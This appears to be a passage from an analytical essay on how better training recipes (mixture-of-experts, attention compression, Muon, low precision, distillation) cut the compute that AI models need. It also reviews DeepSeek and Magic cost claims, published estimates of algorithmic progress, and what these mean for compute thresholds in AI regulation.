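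Legislators have partly anticipated this. The AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary and lists "algorithmic improvements" as a reason. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. California has no such provision for models below 10²⁶ FLOP. Its Department of Technology can recommend new definitions each year, according to the National Law Review, but the legislature would have to adopt them. When it passed the law, the legislature found that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation, according to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025). In South Korea, a model must meet several conditions, including a compute threshold, according to ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, so the law doesn't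 cover a model efficient enough to stay below that threshold.

The faster algorithms improve, the less time the performance effect gives governments. With equal access to recipes and constant compute, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute is 4.2 years behind if efficiency triples every year. Barnett cites estimates as high as sixtyfold a year, which would shorten the delay to about 13 months.

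## What makes a training recipe cheaper

The cost of a training run is

cost = operations needed × price of a chip-hour / operations completed per chip-hour.

A better recipe can reach the same loss with fewer operations, or it can get each chip to complete more operations per hour. Only a reduction in operations is a compute-equivalent gain and shifts the loss curve. Faster operations don't shift the curve, but they let the developer move further along it for the same money.

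### Using part of the model for each token

In an ordinary transformer, each layer contains a network that processes every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that network with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes one way to do this. The router gives every expert a score between 0 and 1, based on how well the token's internal representation matches a vector learned for that expert. It picks the experts with the highest scores and divides each of those scores by their sum to get the expert's weight. Suppose four experts score 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the router picks two. Their weights are 0.8/1.4 = 0.57 and 0.6/1.4 = 0.43. The layer multiplies each chosen expert's output by its weight and adds the results to the output of any shared experts, which process every token.

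DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so the N in 6ND is 37 billion. The effective saving in compute is less than eighteenfold, because a model that used all 671 billion for every token would probably predict better. Still, unused experts require almost no arithmetic. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, found that adding experts consistently lowered the loss when compute was held fixed, according to the notes in *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025). Its K2 model has 384 experts per layer to V3's 256, and both use eight at a time. The newer K3 uses 16 out of 896, according to Moonshot's announcement on its Kimi site.

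The experts still take up memory, and developers spread them over many chips, so tokens have to travel between chips. If the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle. To prevent this, DeepSeek adds a correction to each expert's score. After each training step, the correction is lowered if the expert was overloaded and raised if it was underloaded. It affects which experts the router picks, but not how heavily their outputs are weighted.

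Microsoft's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) measures the effect of traffic between chips by comparing a design that alternates expert layers with ordinary ones against two designs that have experts in every layer. Relative to the alternating design, the two had efficiencies of 0.94 and 1.03 when measured in FLOP, but only 0.73 and 0.82 when measured in training time. A developer who looked only at FLOP would have picked the design with 1.03, which needed about 22 percent more training time than the alternating one to reach the same loss.

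### Attention over long texts

Attention is the part of a transformer that relates each token to earlier ones. In standard attention, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. A running model also keeps data about all the earlier tokens in memory, in the key-value cache. V3 compresses this data. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates the reduction at about 93 percent compared with standard attention. This mainly makes the model cheaper to use.

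DeepSeek's next generation, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), also cuts the number of comparisons. With a million tokens of text, a standard layer compares the newest token with all million. One kind of layer in V4 Pro merges the data for every four tokens into one entry, leaving 250,000 entries, and selects 1,024 of them with a scoring step that takes little compute. Another kind merges every 128 tokens and uses all of the roughly 7,800 resulting entries. Both kinds also use the last 128 tokens unmerged. At this length, V4 Pro needs 27 percent of the operations per token and 10 percent of the cache that its predecessor V3.2 needs, although V4 Pro has more active parameters.

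The savings are much smaller for short texts, and DeepSeek began training V4 on stretches of only about 4,000 tokens before extending them in stages to a million. Because 6ND leaves attention out, it can give the same estimate of training compute for two recipes even when one has a better attention design.

### Muon

Gradients show how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, and an optimizer turns them into parameter updates. The usual optimizer, AdamW, sets the size of each parameter's step separately. Muon, which DeepSeek and Moonshot now use, computes the update for a whole matrix of parameters together.

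Any matrix M can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and Σ contains the strength of each. Muon averages recent gradients into a matrix M, then replaces M with approximately UVᵀ, which keeps the directions and sets every strength to 1. The usual explanation of its advantage is that a few strong directions dominate ordinary updates, so the model is slow to learn what depends on the weak ones.

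Calculating U and V exactly would take too long. DeepSeek instead scales the matrix so that no strength exceeds 1 and repeats a short calculation that changes each strength s to

as + bs³ + cs⁵.

It does this eight times with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315, then twice with a = 2, b = −1.5 and c = 0.5. A direction that starts with a strength of 0.01 reaches 0.40 after three rounds, then alternates between about 0.7 and 1.1 until the last two rounds bring it to 1.00.

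Moonshot reports in *Kimi K2* (2025) that, in its earlier experiments, Muon substantially outperformed AdamW with the same compute, model size and amount of text. Muon could therefore reach the same loss as AdamW in fewer operations. DeepSeek still uses AdamW for a few parts of V4, including the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back.

### Smaller numbers and busier chips

Low-precision arithmetic makes training cheaper by storing numbers in fewer bits. The number of operations stays the same, but chips move less data and can often calculate faster. DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers, where 16 bits had been usual, and described this as the first validation of the method on an extremely large model. According to Patel and colleagues, leading American laboratories had been doing the same for some time.

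V4 stores the parameters of its experts in only 4 bits each. Four bits allow only 16 patterns, which stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. To fit the parameters to these values, each block of 32 shares a scale factor. Dividing by a factor of 1/64, for example, turns parameters of 0.02, −0.06 and 0.09 into 1.28, −3.84 and 5.76, which round to 1.5, −4 and 6. Multiplying by the factor again gives the values the model uses, 0.023, −0.063 and 0.094. DeepSeek introduced this rounding during post-training so that the model could adapt to the errors. On current chips the multiplications run no faster than with 8 bits, so for now the main benefit is lower memory use. DeepSeek expects that future chips could make these multiplications a third more efficient.

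Chips also waste time when they wait for data from other chips. DeepSeek splits V4's experts into groups, so that a chip can calculate with one group while the tokens for the next are still arriving. V4 Pro does 6,144 operations for each byte sent between chips. A connection that carries one gigabyte a second is therefore enough for about six trillion operations a second, and a faster one would add little. DeepSeek measured speedups of 1.5 to 1.73 times for running the model, compared with a strong version without this overlap.

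### Better text and stronger teachers

Removing poor text lets a model learn more from the same number of operations. For V4, DeepSeek filtered out web pages that programs had generated in bulk from templates, and favored long documents such as scientific papers. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a South Korean model that trained on about 8.5 trillion tokens, compared with 10 trillion for its predecessor, yet scored over 30 points higher on some benchmarks. Its developers credit better data processing, but they also chose the text with agent tasks in mind, and a gain on selected benchmarks is weak evidence of how much the loss would fall on other text.

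When good text is scarce, developers can have a model write more, as Moonshot did for K2. Writing this synthetic data also takes compute. A model performs about two operations per parameter to write a token, and training on that token takes about six. If the model writing the text has as many active parameters as the model being trained, writing the text takes a third as much compute as training on it once. If it has five times as many, writing takes 1.7 times as much. The 6ND estimate for the trained model doesn't include this compute, although the developer can spread it over several models by training them on the same text.

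Distillation trains a student model to imitate a stronger teacher. The student can train on text the teacher generates, but it learns more from the teacher's next-token probabilities. After "The ferry leaves at", a real text has one continuation, perhaps "noon". The teacher gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary, so the student also learns that "six" is likely and "blue" is not.

DeepSeek used this method to finish V4. It first trained more than ten specialist models in subjects such as mathematics and coding. The final model then wrote its own answers, and at every token the training program compared the model's probabilities with the specialists' and reduced the difference. V3 had similarly learned some of its reasoning from one of DeepSeek's R1 models.

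Distillation lowers training costs for a developer who already has a good teacher model, but it saves less for the field as a whole because someone had to train the teacher. Distillation is also optional. Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1 without using synthetic text in pretraining or any other company's model as a teacher, and describes it as competitive with models of similar size. Its researchers argue that abilities copied from another model are less robust and harder to build on.

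### The $5.6 million model

DeepSeek-V3 made these savings famous. DeepSeek released the model in December 2024 and reported that it performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the leading closed models. The company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in less than two months, using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
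| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The programmer Willison points out that the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 took 30.84 million chip-hours to train, 11 times as many as V3, on about as much text. Llama, unlike V3, used all its parameters for every token. Training took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama and 3.3 × 10²⁴ for V3 by the 6ND approximation, also a factor of 11. Each chip completed about as many operations a second for Llama (3.3 × 10¹⁴) as for V3 (3.4 × 10¹⁴).

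So almost all of the difference in chip-hours came from doing fewer operations. V3's 8-bit arithmetic should have made each chip faster, but communication between experts probably offset this gain, especially since H800 chips have slower connections than the H100s sold in the United States. Without DeepSeek's engineering work on precision and communication, the percentage saving in chip-hours might have been much smaller than the saving in FLOP.

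The $5.6 million figure for V3 was the rental value of the chips for the final run, though many people took it to be the full cost of development. It excluded salaries, and DeepSeek stated that it also left out earlier research and experiments, as Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* acknowledges. The table also has no entry for training the R1 model that served as a teacher. Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, though DeepSeek shared them with the hedge fund that founded it and used them for much besides V3. They write that the compressed cache alone took a team several months to develop.

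Scaling laws concern single runs, so the chip-hours are the right measure for comparing V3 with Llama. A company copying a published recipe can expect to pay closer to the cost of the final run. But a company that has to invent the recipe needs a research budget many times larger, so the $5.6 million is not evidence that a small developer could have produced V3 first.

### From V3 to V4

DeepSeek released two sizes of V4 in 2026.

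| | V3 | V4 Flash | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Tokens per active parameter | 400 | about 2,400 | about 675 |
| Pretraining compute (6ND) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

With an improved recipe, V4 Flash used about a quarter less compute than V3, yet its base model beat that of V3.2, a later model of V3's size, on 17 of the 24 benchmarks in DeepSeek's own comparison. The margins were mostly modest. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, V4 Flash scored 68.3 percent and V3.2 scored 65.5, but on one set of mathematics problems V4 Flash scored lower, 57.4 to 60.5. Because the architecture, optimizer and data all changed, the comparison can't show which of them helped most.

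Flash is also much cheaper to use, since it has about a third of V3's active parameters. DeepSeek got higher scores with the larger Pro model, which used almost three times as much compute as V3. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* describes a July 2026 update that lifted Flash above the original Pro on independent tests through new fine-tuning, without changing the architecture.

### Magic's comparison

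In September 2026 Magic reported a much larger saving. It matched the loss of V4 Pro's base model with about a fiftieth of the compute, for roughly $500,000. A run ten times larger, which cost about $4 million, did better than every public base model Magic tested.

Magic compared losses in bits per byte, which removes the effect of different tokenizers. The test texts were private code from its own and other startups' projects, recent research papers with few citations, and step-by-step solutions to unpublished mathematics problems. Moonshot's K3 wrote the solutions, and Magic kept those with correct answers. Magic removed any test document that shared a 96-character passage with its own training data or closely resembled something in it. It could not check the other companies' training data, so any test text their models had already seen would favor those models.

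Magic fitted a curve to its own runs and used it to estimate how much compute its recipe would need to match each rival's loss. The table divides the compute each rival used by that estimate.

| Test text | V4 Flash | V4 Pro | Kimi K2 | Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 29 | 48 | 31 | 47 |
| Mathematical solutions | 72 | 127 | 58 | 15 |
| Research papers, all subjects | 24 | 45 | 41 | 35 |
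| Computer science papers | 62 | 120 | 108 | 69 |
| Engineering papers | 26 | 48 | 49 | 38 |
| Physics papers | 16 | 29 | 29 | 24 |
| Mathematics papers | 12 | 21 | 16 | 22 |

Magic attributes these numbers to tens of changes in architecture, optimizer, training objective and data, whose effects multiply. Thirty changes that each raised efficiency by 14 percent would together raise it by a factor of about 50. The small gains must be real and last as models grow, and Magic's three trial runs for each change are meant to check that. Magic also found that it could remove some features common to most language models without harming large models. Microsoft also tests changes on a series of models, with a fixed number of tokens per active parameter, because in its experience the benefits of new designs and data often shrink with scale. Each accepted change becomes part of the baseline for the next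 test.

### How much of the factor of fifty is real

The multipliers are very sensitive to the test text. Between the two largest runs with Magic's current recipe, ten times the compute lowered the loss on private code by only 4 percent, from 0.202 to 0.194 bits per byte. If Magic's training data happened to suit the test code well enough to lower the loss by that much, this alone could produce a tenfold multiplier.

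Differences of that size are plausible. Nemotron used a third less compute than V4 Pro, yet its loss was 9 percent lower on the mathematical solutions and almost equal on private code. Magic also deliberately favors data for coding and AI research over subjects such as local news and sports, and some of its largest multipliers are on computer science papers. A model trained to cover all subjects is at a disadvantage on these tests.

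Another objection is that V4 Pro wasn't meant to minimize training compute. A developer who expects heavy use has reason to train a smaller model on more text than is compute-optimal, because each answer then takes less compute. Microsoft estimates that roughly 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter is compute-optimal for its own designs, but it trains its main models on 500 to 1,000. V4 Pro was trained on 675, which would fit the same policy.

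This explains only a small part of the gap. The refitted Chinchilla formula is only a rough guide here because it describes models that use all their parameters. It implies that training at a ratio of 675 took about 1.2 times the compute necessary for the same loss if V4 Pro's best ratio is 150, and about three times if it is 20. Correcting for this would reduce Magic's factor of 48 on private code to between 16 and 40.

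V4 Pro is also a weak baseline for a headline comparison, because K2 and Nemotron are more efficient on most of the test texts. Newer recipes may narrow the gap further. Moonshot claims that K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, and Magic estimates that Meta's Muse Spark is 3.3 times as efficient as K2. On private code, Magic's recipe is 31 times as efficient as K2's, but if those gains carry over, it is only about 9 to 12 times as efficient as the newer recipes.

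A gain of around ten is therefore easier to believe than one of fifty. The lowest multiplier in the table is 12, and the title of Magic's report claims only "more than 10x". The inference company Fireworks checked the rivals' loss figures, but nobody outside Magic could repeat the measurements on its model, which had not yet been released. Magic also withheld the model's active parameter and token counts. Its FLOP figures, like those for its rivals, count only active parameters, so they don't show how much memory or chip time its recipe needs. At V3's cost per operation, pretraining V4 Pro would have cost about $16 million, roughly 30 times Magic's $500,000, so the saving in money may be smaller than the saving in FLOP.

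The comparison doesn't show whether Magic's curve is steeper or only shifted, because there is only one data point for each rival model. V4 Pro used 3.8 times as much compute as V4 Flash, and Magic's multiplier is 1.7 to 1.9 times larger against Pro than against Flash on every kind of text. This hints at a steeper curve, whose advantage would grow with scale, but Flash and Pro differ in more than compute, and two models are too few to establish a slope.

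Magic also gave its base models brief reinforcement learning and tested them on 400 private competition math problems. The model trained with about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which had roughly matched V4 Pro's loss on code, solved 31 percent of them, while the finished V4 Pro solved 65 percent. The model trained with ten times as much compute solved 72 percent. V4 Pro had presumably received far more reinforcement learning, so the difference may not come from pretraining. But Magic has not yet shown that the base model from the smaller run can be made as capable as the finished V4 Pro.

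## How fast the compute for a fixed result has fallen

Magic compared its recipe with its rivals' at a single point in time. Other researchers have estimated how fast recipes improve across the whole field, measured by how much less compute a fixed result takes each year. Their central estimates range from less than twofold to about sixtyfold a year. Much of this spread arises because the researchers measured different things, but the individual estimates are also very uncertain.

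Some researchers report a yearly factor and others a halving time, the time in which the compute needed for a result falls by half. If the halving time is h months, the yearly factor is

2^(12/h).

If the compute needed for a fixed result halves every 16 months, it falls by a factor of 1.7 a year. Halving every 8 months gives a factor of 2.8 a year, and halving every 2 months gives 64. Over five years, a factor of 3 a year compounds to 243, and a factor of 10 a year compounds to 100,000.

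### Training old and new models to the same score

The most direct way to measure the fall in compute is to train old and new models to the same score and count the operations. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) did this for image classification. The target was the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's five best guesses include the right label 79.1 percent of the time on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. For each later network, Hernandez and Brown multiplied the operations per image by the number of training images and by the number of passes through them needed to match AlexNet.

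EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 1/44 of AlexNet's compute for the same result. It used half as many operations per pass and 22 times fewer passes. GoogLeNet, an earlier network, used 2.6 times as many operations per pass as AlexNet but needed so few passes that it was still 4.3 times as efficient. Hernandez and Brown calculated that the compute needed halved every 16 months over the whole period, or fell by a factor of 1.7 a year. At the traditional pace of Moore's law, chips would have become 11 times as efficient over the same seven years.

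The factor of 44 depends on details that seem minor. Hernandez and Brown lowered the learning rate smoothly for the newer networks instead of in sudden steps, which often raised their measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4 and hardly changed their final accuracy. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been a factor of 30.

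The rate also depends on the task. For a higher target on the same images, the compute needed halved every 17 months, close to the rate for the lower target. But in machine translation it fell 61-fold in three years, or by a factor of 3.9 a year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* criticizes the method for being sensitive to the choice of benchmark and threshold.

Hernandez and Brown think their method underestimates progress, because it starts counting only once somebody has achieved the result. Matching AlexNet with earlier methods would have taken far more compute, and the factor of 44 leaves that improvement out. It also leaves out cheaper arithmetic and better use of chips. For the higher target on ImageNet, the number of operations fell tenfold, while entrants in a public competition cut the cost of reaching it from $2,323 to $12.60, or 184-fold.

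### Estimating progress from published models

Retraining is too expensive when the result to match comes from a large language model. Researchers can instead collect published results from models of different dates and sizes and fit a formula to them. A simple version is

performance = constant + k × ln(C × g^t),

where C is the training compute, t the date in years, g the yearly factor by which recipes improve, and k the benefit of more compute. C × g^t is the model's effective compute.

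Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a more detailed formula of this kind to ImageNet results. They found that the compute needed for a fixed result halved every nine months (95 percent interval 4 to 25 months), which is a fall by a factor of 2.5 a year (1.4 to 8). They also divided past gains in accuracy among algorithms, compute and data using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Algorithms accounted for 25 to 70 percent of the gains and compute for 30 to 55 percent, according to the summary in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024).

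That paper is also the standard source for language models. Its main figures, as given in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), cover 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The pretraining compute needed to reach a fixed perplexity halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.4, and people usually round it to "three times a year". Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that a recalculation with newer data gave the same central estimate but widened the range to between 1.5 and 64.

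### When better recipes come with bigger budgets

A regression can separate the effect of better recipes from that of more compute only if the two vary independently, but they have risen together over time. Suppose every developer multiplies its compute by c each year, and better recipes make each unit of compute g times as effective. Performance then rises by k × (ln c + ln g) a year, where k is the gain per unit of log compute. The same data fit either a large k with slow progress in recipes or a small k with fast progress. If researchers underestimate k, they credit recipes with gains that came from more compute.

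Comparing developers within a single year would solve the problem if they all had equally good recipes, as *Algorithmic progress in language models* assumes. In 2025 Parker Whitfill, a researcher who studies AI progress, objected that some developers have better recipes than others, which could make the paper's estimate much too high or too low. One of the paper's authors, writing for Epoch AI, accepts that the assumption is false and calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Progress might be as much as nine times slower than the paper estimated.

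A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the true yearly factor is 3 and everyone's compute grows 4.5-fold a year. In any one year, a large developer has ten times the compute of a small one, and researchers estimate k from the difference between the two.

| Large developer's recipe, compared with the small developer's | Estimated yearly factor |
|---|---|
| Three times as efficient | 1.3 |
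| Equally efficient | 3 |
| A third as efficient | 32 |

In the last row, the large developer's effective compute is only 3.3 times the small one's, so ten times the compute seems to help about half as much as it really does. One would then attribute the rest of the improvement over time to better recipes. Both kinds of error are plausible, because rich companies can hire the best researchers, while companies short of chips have the most reason to economize.

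### Compute savings from a capability scale

Ho and colleagues, whose capability scale combines many benchmarks, estimated k within families of models that share a recipe, which avoids comparing developers. They had enough data for three families of four models each: Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. On average, k was 0.168, so ten times the compute raised capability by about 0.39 units.

Knowing k makes it possible to subtract the effect of compute from each model's capability. Among the most capable models, the remainder rose by 0.297 units a year. Matching a year's gain with compute alone would take about 6 times as much compute (e^(0.297/0.168)), so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell about sixfold a year.

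| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly gain at constant compute | Yearly factor, most capable models (95% interval) | Yearly factor, most efficient models (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 (2–10) | 8 (6–10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 (1–10) | 4 (3–6) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 (7–50) | 30 (20–40) |

Because k is in the exponent, a modest difference in k between families changes the estimate from 4 to 20. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figures but found no good reason to drop them, so their overall range is 1 (no progress) to 50. The last column follows the models with the best recipes for their compute, whatever their capability. For these models, the central estimate is 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

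The estimate in capability units is less fragile. At constant compute, the most capable models would have gained about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5), compared with the 0.55 they actually gained. On these figures, better recipes and more compute contributed roughly equally to the actual gain.

### Shared progress and "secret sauce"

Another way to deal with Whitfill's objection is to give each developer a term of its own in the regression. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this with 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro. Their formula is

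ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀ C + period + developer + remainder,

where y is the score after a correction for guessing and C the training compute. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which turns an S-curve into a straight line. Ten times the compute adds 0.79, so any other term of size x is worth as much as multiplying the compute by 10^(x/0.79).

Models from the last of three periods scored 0.69 higher than models from the first that used the same compute and came from comparable developers, a gain equivalent to using 7.5 times the compute. The midpoints of those periods are about 20 months apart, so the shared gain is roughly 3.5 times a year.

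The regression gives weak support for any steady rate, even though its result appears to agree with the older estimates. The term for the middle period was 0.70, so all the shared progress happened before the last period. The result also depends on the sample. For the 122 models from ten major developers, the same calculation gives a shared gain of 2.2, statistically indistinguishable from no gain. It gives 51 for the larger half of those models and 1.7 for the smaller half.

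The differences between developers are larger than the shared gain. DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and the most efficient developers used theirs about 61 times as efficiently. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. Mertens and colleagues call the differences between companies "secret sauce", but some of the differences may come from uncounted compute. A small model looks very efficient if it was trained on text generated by a larger model, because the count leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

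Compute mattered far more at the frontier. Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, scored 30.2 percent. GPT-4.5, the best model of the last period, scored 84.6 percent and used almost 5,000 times as much training compute. The regression divides the gain as follows.

| Source of the gain | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Differences between the developers | +0.3 |
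| Differences specific to the two models | −1.3 |
| Total (after rounding) | +2.5 |

Compute alone accounts for more than the whole improvement, because GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's own standards. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's compute, so the regression uses an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If the true figure were a tenth of that, the contribution of compute would fall to about 2.1, still the largest in the table. Mertens and colleagues got similar results without any estimates from that source.

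A more serious limitation is that they left out reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Their data also end in March 2025, when such models were still new. Adding the ten excluded models reduced the estimated role of compute in progress at the frontier, though compute remained the largest factor.

The compute needed to match an existing result fell quickly. In early 2023, the smallest model from a major developer to score 15 percent took about 10²³·¹ FLOP. A later one reached that score with 10²¹·⁴ FLOP, a 50-fold reduction. Including small developers, the reduction was close to 8,000-fold. So in this period developers reached new scores mainly by using more compute, while better training methods mainly let others match those scores with less.

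### Catching up with a known result

The highest well-known estimates measure only this kind of catching up. Scher (2025), in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of twelve score levels, Scher took each model that reached the level with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. For the median level, compute fell by a factor of 16 a year. A weighted average of nine levels gave a factor of 57, rounded to 60 in the title.

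The rate of decline varies greatly with the score chosen. The compute needed for a score of 20 fell by a factor of 8.6 a year, and the compute needed for a score of 45 fell by a factor of about 30,000 a year. The line for 45 covers only seven months of 2025. It starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less. Scher acknowledges that nobody improved the state of the art tenfold in that week. Leaving out the score of 45 lowers the weighted average from 57 to about 25.

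Picking record holders also exaggerates the effect of errors. If someone underestimates a model's compute, that model is likely to set a record, while an overestimate usually has no effect. An early version of the analysis gave a factor of 200 a year because of a few wrong figures. Scher's best guess is a factor of 20 a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200, which seems a fairer summary than the title.

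### Why the published rates differ

Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a fixed result falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The lower end is the estimate for perplexity from 2012 to 2023, and the upper end is Scher's weighted average.

| Source | Result held fixed | Period | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | 2012–2019 | 1.7 | not given |
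| Erdil and Besiroglu | Accuracy on ImageNet | about a decade from 2012 | 2.5 | 1.4–8 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Perplexity | 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8–6.4 |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro score | 2022–2025 | about 3.5 | not given |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined benchmark score | up to 2025 | 6 | 1–50 |
| Scher | Average of ten benchmarks | 2023–2025 | 16 or 57 | 2–200 |

The estimates tend to be higher when the fixed result is a benchmark score. Developers can choose training text that resembles a benchmark, which may raise the score much more than it improves predictions of ordinary text. Recent benchmarks also favor recent models. Scher's index gives a lot of weight to using software tools, which hardly any developer trained models to do in 2023. A model from that year may therefore need enormous compute to score well on tool use.

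Rates of decline measured over short periods are more likely to be extreme. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the compute. At that monthly rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. This calculation treats a difference between two companies' recipes at one time as progress over time.

Distillation from a larger model can also produce very large savings. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the capability of the language model BERT with 3 percent of the compute, not counting BERT's own training. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate. Scher included them, reasoning that developers will normally use existing models to train new ones. A government that wants to know how soon others can reproduce a dangerous model should include distillation. Someone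 forecasting the best models should be more careful about including it, since there is no stronger model to distill them from. Distilled models are also hard to exclude reliably, because developers often don't say how they trained a model.

Finally, the estimate for perplexity covers only pretraining, while benchmark scores usually come from finished models. Improvements in post-training raise the newer estimates, even though the compute figures mostly leave post-training out. Scher thinks post-training used less than a tenth as much compute as pretraining for most of the models, but not for some, such as Grok 4. Reasoning models also get better scores by using more compute for each answer, which training compute doesn't include.

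For pretraining loss, the most useful estimate is still that the compute needed falls about threefold a year, though Whitfill's objection is a reason not to rely on it heavily. For finished models, Epoch AI guesses tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. Its simpler comparison gives a lower rate: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and did much better on MMLU, which implies a factor of 2 to 5 a year. Most of these estimates assume that the gain is the same at every scale, which experiments by Gundlach and colleagues contradict. The faster rates are weak evidence of how far a loss curve has moved, because a training recipe can raise benchmark scores a great deal with only a small effect on loss.

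### Cheaper to train and cheaper to use

Falling prices for using models are a separate matter. For each task, a user pays the price per token times the number of tokens. The price per token depends on chip costs, competition between sellers and model size, as well as algorithms.

Training compute and the cost of use can move in opposite directions. Tadepalli cites an estimate that a developer can cut the compute needed to run a model tenfold by training a smaller one on more text, but that reaching the same result then takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. Conversely, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, which came seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B, beat that model with about a tenth of the training compute. Scher found the newer model more expensive to use, however, because it costs about as much per token and writes many more tokens.

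*The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach, Lynch, Mertens and Thompson, gives the best current estimate that allows for these effects. For the most capable models, they found that the price of a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They then looked only at models with public parameters, where profit margins matter less because many companies can offer the same model. After they also removed the effect of cheaper hardware, a factor of about 1.3 a year, the price of a given score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, still fell by a factor of 3.2 a year, with a 90 percent interval from 1.5 to 6.8. Tadepalli gives the period as April 2024 to November 2025 and notes that the estimate relies on a small set of models. Much larger figures, from 9 to 900 times a year, come from raw prices per token, which ignore how many tokens a model uses.

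The decline of about three times a year in the price of answering questions is close to the best-known estimate for training, which concerns pretraining compute at a fixed perplexity. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares both with an informed guess of about four times a year by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and argues that the three figures describe quite different things. Their similarity is therefore weak evidence for any one of them.

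## Which inventions produced the gains, and at what scale

A yearly rate doesn't show which inventions made training more efficient. Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify them by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, first released in November 2025 and since revised. They attribute most of the fall in the compute needed to reach a given loss to the Transformer, whose advantage over earlier networks seems to grow with compute. Better training text may have improved benchmark scores more than any recent change to the model.

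### Removing one improvement at a time

Gundlach and colleagues took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older one. For each version, they retuned the learning rate and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer | Rescaling them after each layer | 1.87 |
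| AdamW optimizer | Gradient descent with one step size for all parameters | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | Sinusoidal encoding, as in the first Transformers | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a function applied between matrix multiplications | GeLU, an earlier such function | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | under 1.05 |

None of these changes even doubled efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues also found that papers introducing an improvement generally reported larger gains from it than later papers did when they used it only as a baseline.

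Multiplying the gains from separate changes exaggerates the total. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer, close to the 2017 original, by reverting the normalization, position encoding, activation function and learning-rate schedule together. The separate gains multiply to 3.55, but the modern version was 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one. They also compared the modern Transformer with its predecessor, the LSTM. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9.

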